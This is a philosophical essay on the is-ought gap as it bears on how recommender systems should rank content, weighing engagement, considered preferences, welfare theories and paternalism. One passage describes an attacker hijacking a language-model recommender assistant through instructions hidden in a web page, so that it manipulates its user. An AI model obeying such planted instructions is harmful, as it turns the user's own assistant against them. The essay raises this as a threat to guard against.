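Two possible worlds and two possible norms show why this is invalid. Gossip engages users most in one world, and news does in the other. Under one norm, the company should promote whatever engages users most. Under the other, it should promote whatever informs them best, which is news in both worlds.

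| World | Norm | "Users engage most with gossip" | "The recommender should promote gossip" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip engages most | Promote what engages | True | True |
| Gossip engages most | Promote what informs | True | False |
| News engages most | Promote what engages | False | False |
| News engages most | Promote what informs | False | False |

In the second row the premise is true and the conclusion false. More data on gossip could rule out the bottom two rows but could not separate the first row from the second. A further premise has to do that:

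1. Users engage most with gossip.
2. A recommender should promote whatever users engage with most.
3. Therefore, the recommender should promote gossip.

This argument is valid. Its second premise is a bridge premise, a normative claim that connects facts to a conclusion about what ought to be done. Anyone who accepts the engagement figures but rejects the conclusion must reject the bridge premise.

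A bridge premise can also be part of a word's meaning. Singer discusses an invented verb, "to flurg", which means to do something that one ought not to do in front of children. From the fact that Lauren is in front of children, it follows that she ought not to flurg, but she can't learn from this which acts to avoid. Platforms use words such as "clickbait", "toxic" and "low-quality" in a similar way. If "clickbait" partly means "a post that doesn't deserve its clicks", then the label is a value judgment, even when software applies it.

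A company might try to do without a bridge premise by defining "a good recommendation" to mean one that users engage with. The philosopher G. E. Moore coined the term "naturalistic fallacy" in 1903 for this kind of move, which defines "good" as a natural property such as being pleasant. His test was to ask whether a thing with that property is good. The question "This video is engaging, but is it a good recommendation?" makes sense, and people often ask it. If "good" meant "engaging", the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.

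A well-known weakness of Moore's test is that it shows only that "good" and "engaging" differ in meaning, not whether they refer to the same thing. People could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O before chemists discovered that it is. But a company can't establish what a good recommendation is by writing a definition, just as chemists couldn't establish what water is that way. Clarke-Doane (2026) presses a newer version of the question in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, arguing that even knowing what we ought to do, if that is a fact like any other, would not settle what to do.

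Many writers also use "naturalistic fallacy" for Hume's problem, but the distinction matters because a company can avoid Moore's mistake and still make Hume's. For example, it might accept that "good" doesn't mean "engaging" and still derive a ranking rule from engagement figures alone.

### Candidates for the bridge

A company that wants to serve its users could hold that a recommender should show people what they choose, what they would endorse on reflection, or what makes them better off. Suppose Ana mostly clicks on celebrity feuds. On reflection, she believes she should be following a war in which her country is fighting. She sleeps and feels best on days when she watches gardening videos. These facts are consistent, but the first standard would fill her feed with feuds, the second with war reports and the third with gardening. The company can't determine which standard to use by learning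 more about Ana.

The case for giving people what they choose is that adults are entitled to run their own lives, and that a company that overrules them may be mistaken or self-interested. This is convincing for choices that people make knowingly and that affect nobody else. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) raise a harder case, in which a platform can infer that a user who wants to watch dieting videos has an eating disorder. They ask whether it is reasonable, or even obligatory, to thwart the user's wishes if research indicates that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people with the disorder. Someone who answers yes can still hold that platforms should give people what they choose, but has to add an exception. Anyone who holds this view also has to specify which choices count, since Maya, who watched gossip until one in the morning,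 also chose to switch on the bedtime lock.

A standard based on what people would endorse handles the dieting videos better, at least for a user who, when well, would want the platform to withhold them. *Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* (2023) asks whether what people want, which companies claim to give them, differs from what engages them. If it does, companies have to find out what people want by some other means, and no log records what a person would have said with better information and more time to think. Brown argues that recommender systems influence who their users are, so Ana's outlook when she reflects may come partly from her feed. People might also endorse something ugly. In the Twitter audit, ranking by users' stated wishes spared them attacks on their own side but not attacks on the other.

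Almost everyone agrees that making people better off counts for something, but theories of welfare differ on what "better off" means. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* is unusual in stating its view openly. It defines welfare in terms of net utility, so readers who think that is the wrong measure of a good life can see where they disagree. The paper deals with suggestions about where to go, which require a journey even if the visit is disappointing. It argues that if a suggestion might well leave the user worse off, the recommender should either offer something safer or make no suggestion.

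All of these premises concern only the user. A false rumour about a neighbour might be what its readers would choose, endorse and enjoy, but the neighbour would still have grounds to complain.

Stating a bridge premise doesn't justify it. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), AI agents defended rival philosophical positions while an adjudicator ruled on the criticisms. One agent relied on the stated premise that practices are justified if they align with an essential structure of lived experience. The adjudicator ruled against the agent because it had never defended that premise. The ruling also suggests, mistakenly, that an unjustified premise would make the argument invalid. The argument would still be valid, but it would give nobody a reason to believe its conclusion. The is-ought objection was among the most damaging to all three positions in the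 debates, and the adjudicator upheld it in nearly every case. One adjudicator's rulings are weak evidence about who was right, but they illustrate that the objection can be raised against any position.

### Copying what people do

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, use the is-ought gap to argue against building machines that imitate human behaviour. They write about AI in general, with examples such as chatbots and driverless cars, so applying their argument to recommender systems extends it.

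A "mimetic" approach copies what people do or say, while an "anchored" one ties the machine's behaviour to things valuable in themselves, such as honesty, fairness or health. A mimetic machine would therefore be as honest as the average person, whereas an anchored one would be honest even if most people were not.

Kim and colleagues' main cautionary example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began replying in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair that learned by watching pedestrians did much better, because the pedestrians kept politely to the right. They suggest that a crowded New York street might have produced a "demon wheelchair" instead. Both systems learned by imitation. The wheelchair behaved well because its designers had picked well-behaved people for it to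 imitate, and picking them took a moral judgment that the data did not contain.

A defender of imitation can add a catch-all premise, such as "machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values". Kim, Donaldson and Hooker accept that this closes the logical gap, but they argue in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) that the premise is plainly unacceptable. Most people cheat a little, and whole societies have practised and condoned slavery. Trainers can keep bad examples away from the machine, but then its norms come from the trainers' own principles, which they ought to state and defend. The 2018 paper adds that the premise defeats itself, because people don't want to have all the values they observe in other people.

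This is a good reply to the premise as worded, but it applies less well to feeds. Tay became abusive because it imitated abusive people, whereas a recommender learns what its users like without imitating what they do. The matching premise for a feed is that it should satisfy people's preferences, and the fact that people cheat is no objection to that. A better counterexample would be users who enjoy videos of strangers being humiliated. A defender of engagement could narrow the premise to say that a feed should satisfy people's preferences unless doing so harms somebody else. Kim and colleagues could fairly reply that this exception comes from a principle about harm and not from the clicks. But the narrowed premise might still be sensible, and their argument doesn't refute it.

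Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, extends the point to everything an AI system might learn from people's preferences, including their choices, rankings, corrections and stated wishes. All of these are descriptive. Someone may pick option A over option B from a deep ethical commitment or on a whim, and Spizzirri concludes that no amount of behavioural data can show which. He writes mainly about language models and other general AI systems, but clicks and survey answers are the same kind of data.

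His argument conflates two problems. The first is whether Ana clicked on a whim or from conviction, which is a fact about her. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem explains why her behaviour alone can't reveal it, but a company that could read her mind would know. That company would still face the second problem, Hume's question of whether a feed ought to serve whims.

Spizzirri considers the reply that designers don't derive values from data, but assume a framework, for example that each person has a utility function, and use data to fill in the numbers. He answers that this assumption is a normative commitment "disguised as a modeling choice". It is a commitment, but any argument for a standard needs one somewhere, so the fair complaint is only that it is disguised. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) describes a way to make the commitment explicit. The designer first answers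 a normative question about what they value, and a statistical model then estimates that value from behaviour. The paper applies this method to data from millions of Twitter users. The designer's answer still needs defending, because the fact that a designer values something doesn't establish that it should be the standard.

More broadly, *The Specification Trap* argues against any fixed description of human values that a system keeps optimising after the world has changed. Spizzirri allows that a fixed description is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor from outside. A recipe recommender may well qualify, but the case is harder to make for a social media feed that changes the tastes its designers fitted it to.

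### Attempts to get round the gap

Prior anticipated the reply that his conclusion about tea and New Zealanders isn't normative, and Magnus and Mandle explain the problem with this reply. Suppose we classify "either the English commonly drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot" as a factual claim. Together with the factual premise that tea-drinking is not common in England, it entails that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is clearly normative. Singer's model avoids this problem by counting the "either/or" claim as normative, because it excludes some combinations of world and norm. The argument above therefore has a normative premise. Prior's original argument does derive the claim from the fact that the English commonly drink tea, but only because the claim gives no guidance in any world where that fact holds. In the same way, a company could use the fact that its users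 like gossip to prove that either they like gossip or it should show everyone only tax law, but this wouldn't help it decide how to rank items.

John Searle's 1964 attempt is more useful. If Jones says "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars", it seems to follow that Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars. Searle thought the meaning of "promise" justified this step, since to promise is to take on an obligation. Magnus and Mandle note that the step holds only if other things are equal. Jones owes nothing if he was acting in a play, and perhaps he shouldn't pay if Smith would use the money to commit atrocities. Critics can also say that Searle tacitly assumes people ought to keep their promises.

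Whoever is right about that, hardly anyone denies that companies should normally keep their promises, so an app that promises to recommend ethically produced food ought to do so. *Ethics of Food Recommender Applications* (2020) argues that such an app has to explain what it means by the value it advertises, how it turns that value into recommendations, and what other goals affect the result. Otherwise the company and its users may agree on a phrase but mean different things by it. Searle's argument doesn't support ranking by engagement, though, because people don't promise anything by clicking, and a company that counts clicks has not promised to rank by them. A promise also doesn't show that what was promised is wise. If Facebook's 2018 aim of showing more posts from friends and family was a promise, users could complain when it was broken, but it wouldn't prove that such posts matter more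 than newspaper articles.

Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that we can derive value judgments from facts about things that have a function. If a watch keeps terrible time and is too heavy to carry, it follows that it is a bad watch, because calling it a watch implies what it is for. By the same reasoning, we could work out what makes a good recommender from what recommenders are for.

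People disagree about what recommender systems are for. Cunningham reports that platforms rank by engagement because it keeps users coming back, so to an operator a good recommender is one that retains users. Stray and colleagues list users, content creators, platforms and even non-users among those a recommender has to serve, and observe that every recommender must be useful to its operator by some measure. Said and colleagues therefore want researchers to ask whom a system is good for, from which perspective and in which context. For example, a musician who wants listeners and a listener who wants familiar songs can both consider the same system bad.

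MacIntyre's argument does work where people agree about a recommender's function. If a home-repair site sends someone with a dripping tap through six videos when one short video would do, its recommender is bad, and no further premise seems necessary. Even then, a recommender can be good of its kind without being worth using, just as a lock pick can be good at opening locks in cases where nobody should use it.

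Magnus and Mandle's own reply is more persuasive. Singer's proof covers deductive arguments, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion, and most good reasoning isn't deductive. Chemists, for example, melt one sample of bismuth and infer the melting point of all bismuth. Similarly, if Nate is about to step into an open pit without noticing, it is reasonable to conclude directly that you ought to warn him. You could write out the link as a premise ("warn people who are about to fall into pits") or treat it as a rule for moving from the fact to the conclusion. Either way, you would reach the same conclusions and run the same risk of error. On this view, we create the gap between facts and obligations when we insist on writing down the premise, and whether to insist is a practical decision rather than a logical requirement.

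They think spelling out the reasoning can be valuable when people don't share enough background, because others can then examine it. "This post is a scam that empties people's bank accounts, so the feed shouldn't promote it" is like the warning to Nate, and a company would be wasting time if it wrote out the premise. But "People click on this most, so the feed should promote it" relies on a rule that informed people dispute, and the guest with the potato chips and the Twitter users who disliked the political tweets in their feeds are ordinary exceptions to it. So even someone who thinks bridging Hume's gap is optional has good reason to ask for the bridge premise here.

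The deductive question isn't settled either. In *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap*, Maitzen (1998) disputes Toomas Karmo's argument that no valid argument from non-ethical premises to an ethical conclusion can have all true premises.

In a newer proposal, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell point out that we learn about our own values much as we learn about other things, which seems to require evidence that crosses the is-ought gap. They suggest that the brain's reward signals are that evidence. They compare values to a fictional character. We can have beliefs about Harry Potter and learn more about him, but only through pages and screens, and similarly we can learn about our values only through the rewards we feel.

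If reward is only evidence of value, a person can sometimes explain it away. Someone who laughs at a video of a stranger's humiliation can attribute the laugh to clever editing and conclude that they don't value such things. Treating reward as evidence avoids a problem with the cruder view that reward is what we value. In symposium slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx observes that we treat compulsive doomscrolling as pathological and can resist it on reflection, which would make little sense if reward itself were the goal. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, also argues that identifying a person's values with the brain's representations of reward is incomplete.

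If Wentworth and Lorell are right, they have explained how Ana discovers what she values, but that she values it is still a fact about her. Concluding that her feed should serve it requires a bridge premise. The company also has less direct evidence of her values than Ana does. It sees her click, which comes before she has watched anything, and never sees the reward. Their account therefore supports asking people about a video after they have watched it more than it supports counting how many opened it.

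### Values that people hold and values that bind them

Value-sensitive design, an approach to building technology around the values of the people it affects, has to deal with the difference between facts and values in practice. Stray and colleagues apply it to recommender systems and hold that this work requires moral and philosophical reflection in addition to empirical study and engineering. They adopt the field's definition of values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life".

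On that definition, researchers can discover values with a survey. Kim and colleagues warn that "values" can also mean ethical principles, which observation can't establish. Suppose most users of a job site say in a survey that they consider it important to see only applicants of their own ethnic group. That is a value in the first sense, but it doesn't give the site a reason to build the filter.

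Stray and colleagues get from the first sense to a recommendation through the bridge premise that the values of everyone affected by a design should matter in the design process. This premise is broader than one that mentions only users. They drew up a list of values from earlier compilations and their own judgment, then had about 40 people from companies, universities and civil society groups rate how important each value was for a particular kind of recommender. They used the ratings and a workshop to refine the list. They sensibly did not present it as universal, since the opinions of 40 people could not make it universal.

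They also explain why a designer can't avoid the problem by only trying to prevent harm. A rule against promoting false news, for example, doesn't determine which of the day's true stories to put first.

### What the gap does not prove

Hume's point is compatible with using data. The valid argument about gossip has a factual premise, and if users prefer news, the argument fails however good its bridge premise is. Kim and colleagues observe that moral instructions almost always have the form "if the facts are such-and-such, then do A". Their own method uses facts in this way. For example, someone might steal a watch from a shop because they want it and can get away with it. The test is whether the thief can rationally believe that those reasons would still hold if everyone who had them did the same. If everyone stole, shops would tighten security and nobody would get away with it, so the theft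 fails the test. The test comes from ethics, but what shops would do is an empirical question, and even an opinion poll might help answer it.

The same reasoning could apply to a publisher who writes misleading headlines because readers trust headlines. If every publisher did this, readers would presumably stop trusting headlines. Data on how readers react to being misled would therefore help show whether the practice passes the test, and thus whether a feed that adopted the test should promote such headlines.

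The gap between facts and standards doesn't favour any rival to engagement either. Supporters of newest-first ranking also need a normative premise, as does a critic who argues that the ranked feed should change because it contains more anger than the newest-first feed. The critic's missing premise might be that feeds should not make people angrier than they would otherwise be, which is plausible but has exceptions, since some news ought to make people angry.

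Survey answers are facts too, and Kim and colleagues count copying them as imitation. They make much the same point about votes. The Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a driverless car should save in a crash, gathered over 30 million responses, and one research team proposed using a points-based voting rule to combine them. Kim and colleagues reconstruct this reasoning as relying on the premise that the option with the most points is the right thing to do. They doubt that premise, and point out that Pennsylvania denied black men the vote in 1838 after a constitutional convention backed the measure 77 to 45.

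An argument for following a citizens' assembly on ranking would also need a bridge premise, perhaps that a platform should follow the decision of a fairly chosen group that has heard the evidence. Many people would find this easier to accept than the premise that a platform should follow clicks. They could accept it without believing that assemblies are always right, because a fair vote can give a group the authority to decide even when it decides badly.

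Singer's proof also doesn't show that values are arbitrary or that one standard is as good as another. It works whether norms vary between cultures or are the same for everyone, so it can't settle which is true. Spizzirri argues that even if there are objective moral facts, we would still have to find out what they are and how to tell when our data tracked them. Choosing a standard would then be a hard estimation problem, not a matter of taste.

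Magnus and Mandle draw a comparison with science, where past observations don't logically guarantee anything about tomorrow, yet some forecasts are far better than others. Bridge premises can also be better or worse. We can test them by asking what each implies for the user with an eating disorder or the neighbour in the rumour, and whether its supporters would still accept it if they were the ones who lost by it. "Promote whatever users click on most" does badly in both cases. "Promote what is good for users" does better in the first, provided someone can explain what is good for them.

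## Standards based on what is good for the individual user

A company that wants to promote what is good for its users needs an account of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually group these accounts into three families. According to preference theories, people's lives go well when they get what they want. In hedonist theories, lives go well when they feel good. According to objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. People often want one thing on impulse and another on reflection, so preference theories yield two standards, for a total of four.

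Suppose Nadia, a nurse, opens an app on the bus home after a late shift. The app has four items to rank: a video of two drivers screaming at each other over a parking space, a ten-minute Portuguese lesson, a comedy sketch, and a long post by her old friend Jo, whose marriage has just ended.

At that moment Nadia most wants to watch the drivers. When she thinks calmly about her bus rides, she wants to spend them learning Portuguese, because her partner's parents speak little else. The sketch would give her the most pleasure. Jo's post would make her sad, and she has more or less decided to let their twenty-year friendship lapse, but answering the post would save the friendship.

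The four standards would order the items roughly like this, with 1 at the top of the feed:

| Item | Actual preferences | Considered preferences | Good experience | Objective goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking row | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Portuguese lesson | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Comedy sketch | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Jo's post | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Each standard ranks a different item first, so the choice of standard matters. But the lesson and the sketch both rank above the parking row under three of the four standards, so a company that can't decide between them still has some reason to rank the parking row lower.

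### The case for each theory

A standard based on actual preferences lets Nadia decide how to spend her evening, but preferences can rest on mistakes, as with the man who clicked on the miracle diet. Philosophers who defend preference theories often respond by counting only the preferences a person would keep if better informed, which is a step towards considered preferences.

Hedonists can say that a video could hardly be good for Nadia if it made no difference to how she felt. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to do things and know people, not just feel as if they do. A feed of excellent sketches could amuse Nadia on every bus ride for a year without her learning any Portuguese or spending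 time with Jo.

Experience is also hard to measure, and preferences easily slip back in as a substitute. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* defines the net utility of an outing as the benefit the person experiences minus the cost of getting there. It offers two tests, either of which a system could apply before recommending anything:

probability that net utility is at least zero ≥ α

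expected regret ≤ ε

Regret is the net utility of the best available outing minus that of the recommended one. The designer chooses the thresholds α and ε. Suppose a restaurant across town has a benefit of 8 and a travel cost of 6, for a net utility of 2. If those estimates are reliable, it passes the first test. A café round the corner has a benefit of 5 and a travel cost of 1, for a net utility of 4. Recommending the restaurant therefore carries a regret of 2, which fails the second test if the tolerance is below 2.

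However, the paper's formula calculates the benefit of an outing from how well its features match the person's tastes, so it uses preference as a proxy for experience. The same method would give the parking video a high score because Nadia likes public arguments, no matter how irritable it left her.

Jo's post is the best argument for an objective list. If Nadia let the friendship go and never missed it, many people would still think she had lost something. But somebody has to write the list and decide how much each good counts. It also seems odd to call something good for Nadia if she does not care about it at all. A feed of lectures that she neither wants nor enjoys would probably do her little good, even if knowledge is on the list. In a more plausible version, knowledge and friendship benefit people who take some part in them willingly. A company that adopted this version would still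 have to pay attention to what Nadia wants.

### Asking people what they want

Writers on recommender systems have shown the most interest in considered preferences. In a paper on language models and online public debate, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) criticise current systems for "narrow behaviorism", meaning that they infer people's interests mainly from clicks, pauses and similar behaviour. Such behaviour reflects choices among the options people happen to notice, rather than considered preferences, which require adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control.

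Lazar and colleagues give the example of outrage. Many users complain about the heated tone of online argument but engage with it anyway. The paper suggests that these users may underestimate how much it harms them over time, lack good alternatives or give in to impulse. The right remedy depends on the explanation. If Nadia doesn't realise how the parking row will leave her feeling, the app could warn her. If she watches it because everything else on offer is dull, the app could search more widely. If she knows how she will feel but watches on impulse, she may need a limit that she set beforehand.

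The company can't tell from her viewing record which remedy she needs because, as Brown also points out, people can watch the same video for very different reasons.

Lazar and colleagues therefore propose recommenders, built on language models, that ask people what they want. The system would keep a written description of the user's preferences, which the user could read and correct, and a record of what it had already shown. It would gather items, possibly from across the web, and rank them by how well their content matched the description. Nadia might tell it, "Something light for five minutes after a late shift, then Portuguese. No fights." *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* (Schuster and Lazar, 2024) proposes a similar system that would ask follow-up questions, discuss particular recommendations and, if the user had told it to, nudge them when they acted on impulse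 too often.

There is some evidence that people benefit when a system aims at what they ideally want. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) reports an experiment with 6,488 people that compared recommendations based on their actual preferences with ones based on their ideal preferences. The ideal recommendations got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off, were more likely to think their time was well spent, and were willing to pay more. People may feel obliged to say that time spent on worthy content was well spent, so their greater willingness to pay is reassuring.

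Lazar and colleagues discuss several serious practical objections. Most people like a feed that requires no effort, and they concede there is "no easy solution" to this. Another objection is that language models may not keep a stable picture of someone's values. In reply, they cite research in which written preference profiles performed about as well as matrix factorisation, a standard method that predicts people's ratings from patterns in everyone's ratings. If "performed" means predicting ratings or choices, this is weak support, because Lazar and colleagues reject past behaviour as the measure of what people want.

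The third objection is that an attacker could use the assistant to manipulate its user. An attacker can hijack a language model by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, and a hijacked assistant would have a detailed description of its user to exploit. Lazar and colleagues consider this threat serious but not clearly worse than the present situation. That seems to understate the threat, since people will tell a helpful assistant things that click logs don't contain.

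### Whose reflection counts?

Even a perfect interviewer would have to decide how much Nadia must know before her preferences count as considered. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed a demanding standard, roughly that what is good for someone is what they would want for themselves if they had full and vivid information and reasoned without error.

A fully informed Nadia would know how every friendship, career and language course would turn out, and she would have heard every joke, so she might find the sketch stale and have no use for the lesson. Railton deals with part of this problem by asking what the informed Nadia would want the actual, ignorant Nadia to want. But the philosopher Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that so much knowledge could change a person's whole outlook. The informed Nadia might even look down on the actual one. After such a change, Rosati argued, it is unclear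 why the actual person should accept the informed one's advice.

Lazar and colleagues ask only that the adviser have adequate information, which keeps the adviser recognisable as the user, but somebody has to decide what is adequate. A modest amount is probably enough for ranking posts, such as how long an item takes and how people usually feel after it. Nadia would still plainly be herself if she knew that much. A bigger decision, such as whether to give up on Jo, would take more information and leave more room for dispute about who is speaking for Nadia.

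Asking people what they want can also create the preference it was meant to discover. Brown accepts the view of some psychologists that people construct some preferences only when asked about them, and King (2019), in *Presumptuous aim attribution, conformity, and the ethics of artificial social cognition*, explains how a suggestion can do the same. In his example, he wants to do something outdoors on a sunny Saturday but has nothing particular in mind. A friend suggests water skiing. He agrees, watches a video about it and gets excited. When she then suggests a hike instead, he is disappointed, although he would have agreed to the hike just as readily if she had suggested it first.

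King's general aim was to be active outdoors, and either outing would have satisfied it. His behaviour would have seemed to prove, wrongly, that he had wanted to water-ski all along. Similarly, Nadia may want only "something light" when the app shows her a particular comedian. If she watches, the app records a taste for that comedian, and after a few weeks she actually develops that taste.

When people have poor options for long enough, they may come to want only what is available. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's standard illustration is the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) finds something similar in a theoretical model of feeds, where algorithms that aggressively promote a certain set of items make users prefer an increasingly narrow range.

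Perhaps a recommender could avoid changing people's tastes at all. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) gives an algorithm that, in a mathematical model, chooses a mix of content that leaves a person's initial preferences approximately unchanged. Those preferences must be known, and the available content must be varied enough. The algorithm's total loss, compared with always matching the initial preferences, grows with the logarithm of time, so the average loss per recommendation shrinks towards zero.

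But initial preferences are not always worth preserving. Someone who grew up with one radio station may come to a music app wanting only what that station played, and an app that preserved those tastes would preserve the effects of having had few options. Lazar and colleagues' definition helps here because it is based on what people would choose from a richer set of options. However, showing someone an unfamiliar option once won't undo years of adaptation. A company would have to let people live with better options for a while before asking what they prefer, and that experience would itself change their preferences.

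### Authenticity and moral skill

Some philosophers judge a feed more by whether it lets users run their own lives and what sort of people it helps them become than by how much it satisfies them.

Brown's standard is authenticity. He builds on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. In his view, people are more authentic when they act on desires they endorse and when they understand themselves. He argues that feeds make the first condition harder to meet by relying on behaviour that is weak evidence of which desires people endorse.

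Brown cites an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song that let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept them to the end. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. This is better evidence of conflicting wants than a survey answer, because the participants gave something up.

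Feeds can help with the second condition. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. If she had been able to specify everything she saw, she might never have seen them. Brown therefore wants feeds to show users which people they are treated as similar to, and to ask whether they would like more of what those people like.

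He also wants explanations, because people misread their feeds. In another of his examples, a progressive Muslim woman named Farah keeps seeing posts aimed at religious conservatives. She concludes that she must be behaving like one, and distances herself from her conservative relatives. But she may be seeing the posts because she lives in a neighbourhood with many Muslims.

Brown recognises that more control over a feed can hinder self-discovery. This conflict is greatest for people who are ashamed of what they want. Suppose someone in House's position wished not to be attracted to women. A feed that followed this second-order desire would hide the series that might have helped her. Second-order desires can come from shame or other people's expectations as well as from reflection, so a feed should not always follow them.

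Schuster and Lazar start from the idea that people owe one another attention, and that attending well is a skill learned by practice. They assess attention by what a person attends to, how much, in what way and for what reasons. If Nadia reads Jo's post because she enjoys the drama, she attends to the right thing, perhaps for long enough, but for a poor reason.

On this view, a recommender could always put the right posts first and still fail Nadia. If she thinks of Jo only when the app shows her a post, she will forget Jo as soon as the ranking changes. Schuster and Lazar also worry that people who leave the choice to a feed will get worse at choosing, just as drivers of semi-autonomous cars tend to stop watching the road.

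They admit that their evidence about feeds is indirect and correlational, but reply that platforms have refused researchers the access needed to gather better evidence. The comparison with cars is suggestive, but people also rely on calendars to remember friends' birthdays, and few think this has made anyone a worse friend. The worry also applies to the assistant Schuster and Lazar propose, unless its reminders get Nadia to decide for herself whom she wants to keep up with. Their standard is partly moral and partly about Nadia's welfare. Jo benefits from Nadia's attention, but whether Nadia benefits depends on the theory of welfare.

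### Long-term user value

Companies need a more practical standard, and Moehring and colleagues propose "long-term user value", which they define as "outcomes that align with individual users' deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations". This is a considered-preference standard that lets each platform decide how to meet it. They want the law to require platforms to offer adults at least one feed designed to provide long-term user value and, outside the United States, to make that feed the default for everyone.

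Moehring and colleagues would learn what users value by giving more weight to behaviour that is deliberate, takes effort, states a preference outright or has a clear meaning. Filling in a survey or changing a setting, which is deliberate and fairly clear, would count for more than resharing a link without opening it, which is impulsive and easy. The categories are rough, as the researchers acknowledge, since a long comment may be a careful reply or a rant.

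The best evidence, in their view, is a preference that the user has set directly. But only 1% or 2% of users use such controls, according to Jonathan Stray, who worked on *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. When a user hasn't set a preference, a company can look at which accounts they follow or run surveys. For the many people who never answer surveys, it can use other people's answers to predict what they would have said.

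King objects morally to predictions of this kind. He imagines an administrator who gives a student, Celina, a job selling university merchandise because he assumes that a cheerful, attractive young woman will enjoy the attention. Celina would have picked the same job for her own reasons, but the administrator still presumed that she was like other people who resemble her. King argues that recommenders make such presumptions automatically and on a huge scale, and that they push people towards conformity because people tend to accept what a system offers. This is a reason to let users see and correct a prediction, even if it is usually accurate.

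Platforms already use many other signals, mostly alongside engagement. Stray and Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee who also worked on the paper, described several to Hendrix in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024). YouTube asks viewers whether a video was informative, inspiring, funny or misleading, and predicts whether people would call it sensational or authoritative. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Facebook and Instagram let users hide any post by clicking a small cross on it. People use the cross much more than other controls, and their use of it agrees well with what they say about posts in surveys.

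Such signals are useful because engagement can be misleading. Moehring and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

In a 2019 experiment, Facebook removed the quality terms, such as predictions of clickbait and authoritativeness, from the ranking for a group of users, and those users ended up using the platform less. According to Iyer, the quality terms reduced engagement at first and took two years to show a benefit. Moehring and colleagues also cite studies in which combining survey answers with engagement increased the satisfaction people reported, and others in which ranking by different values reduced engagement by only a low to moderate amount.

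These results undermine the excuse that a company can't afford to consider anything besides engagement. They are weaker evidence about whether users are better off, since Facebook's experiment measured only use of the platform.

Moehring and colleagues propose regret as a check. If many users regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control, the platform is not serving their long-term preferences. They cite a 2024 Harris Poll in which almost half of Generation Z users regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, while far fewer regretted YouTube or Netflix. But someone may be glad to have a TikTok account because all their friends have one, and still wish the app had never been invented. A survey meant to test the ranking should ask people whether they regret their own time on the app.

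### The charge of paternalism

Suppose a video app ranks a Portuguese lesson above a video of an argument about parking because the company believes that Nadia, a user, will be glad of the lesson later. She could call this paternalism, meaning that the company has overridden her wishes for her own good. She is an adult on her way home from work, and she wanted to watch the argument.

Iyer responds to a similar charge, that platforms are engaged in social engineering, by saying that "not making a choice is still a choice". He says that ranking political and health posts by engagement is not the natural state of things and has its own effects. When he worked at Meta, publishers told the company that its incentives led them to publish things they weren't proud of.

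Any ranking has to put something first. This is a good reply to a company that ranks by engagement and claims to leave people alone, but it does not make all steering equally acceptable. A waiter has to read out the specials in some order, but that doesn't entitle him to serve you half the chips you ordered. Nadia's complaint is about why the company steers her and whether she can refuse, and a company can do better or worse on both.

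If Nadia told the app last Sunday to hold back fights after late shifts, the app is only following her instructions when it does so. Most people in the screen-time experiment wanted that kind of help. If the company is guessing that she would have given this instruction, she can fairly ask to see the guess and change it. If the company promotes Jo's post because friendship is good for her, although she has thought about it and decided otherwise, it is overriding her, and the fact that every feed has some order doesn't justify that.

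Letting Nadia switch back to the ordinary feed would answer part of the complaint, but less of it than it seems, because few people change their settings and so nearly everyone sees the default. A company should therefore choose a default that most users would accept if it explained its reasons, and make the alternative easy to find.

The objection is much weaker for children, since adults routinely override children's wishes for their own good. Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms give minors a feed designed for long-term value by default, or a non-personalised one if the platform knows too little about what is valuable to them.

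### When the user approves and somebody else suffers

Nadia also belongs to a local group that is campaigning against a doctor. A member posts the doctor's home address with a photograph of her front door. Nadia wants to see the post, and she still wants to after a night's sleep and with all the facts. She enjoys the excitement, and she has made several close friends through the campaign. All four theories of welfare give the app some reason to promote the post.

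A defender of objective goods might answer that cruelty is bad for Nadia, whatever she thinks. That may be true, but it is the wrong reason to demote the post. The doctor has a complaint because of what the post does to her, and she would have the same complaint if it did Nadia no harm.

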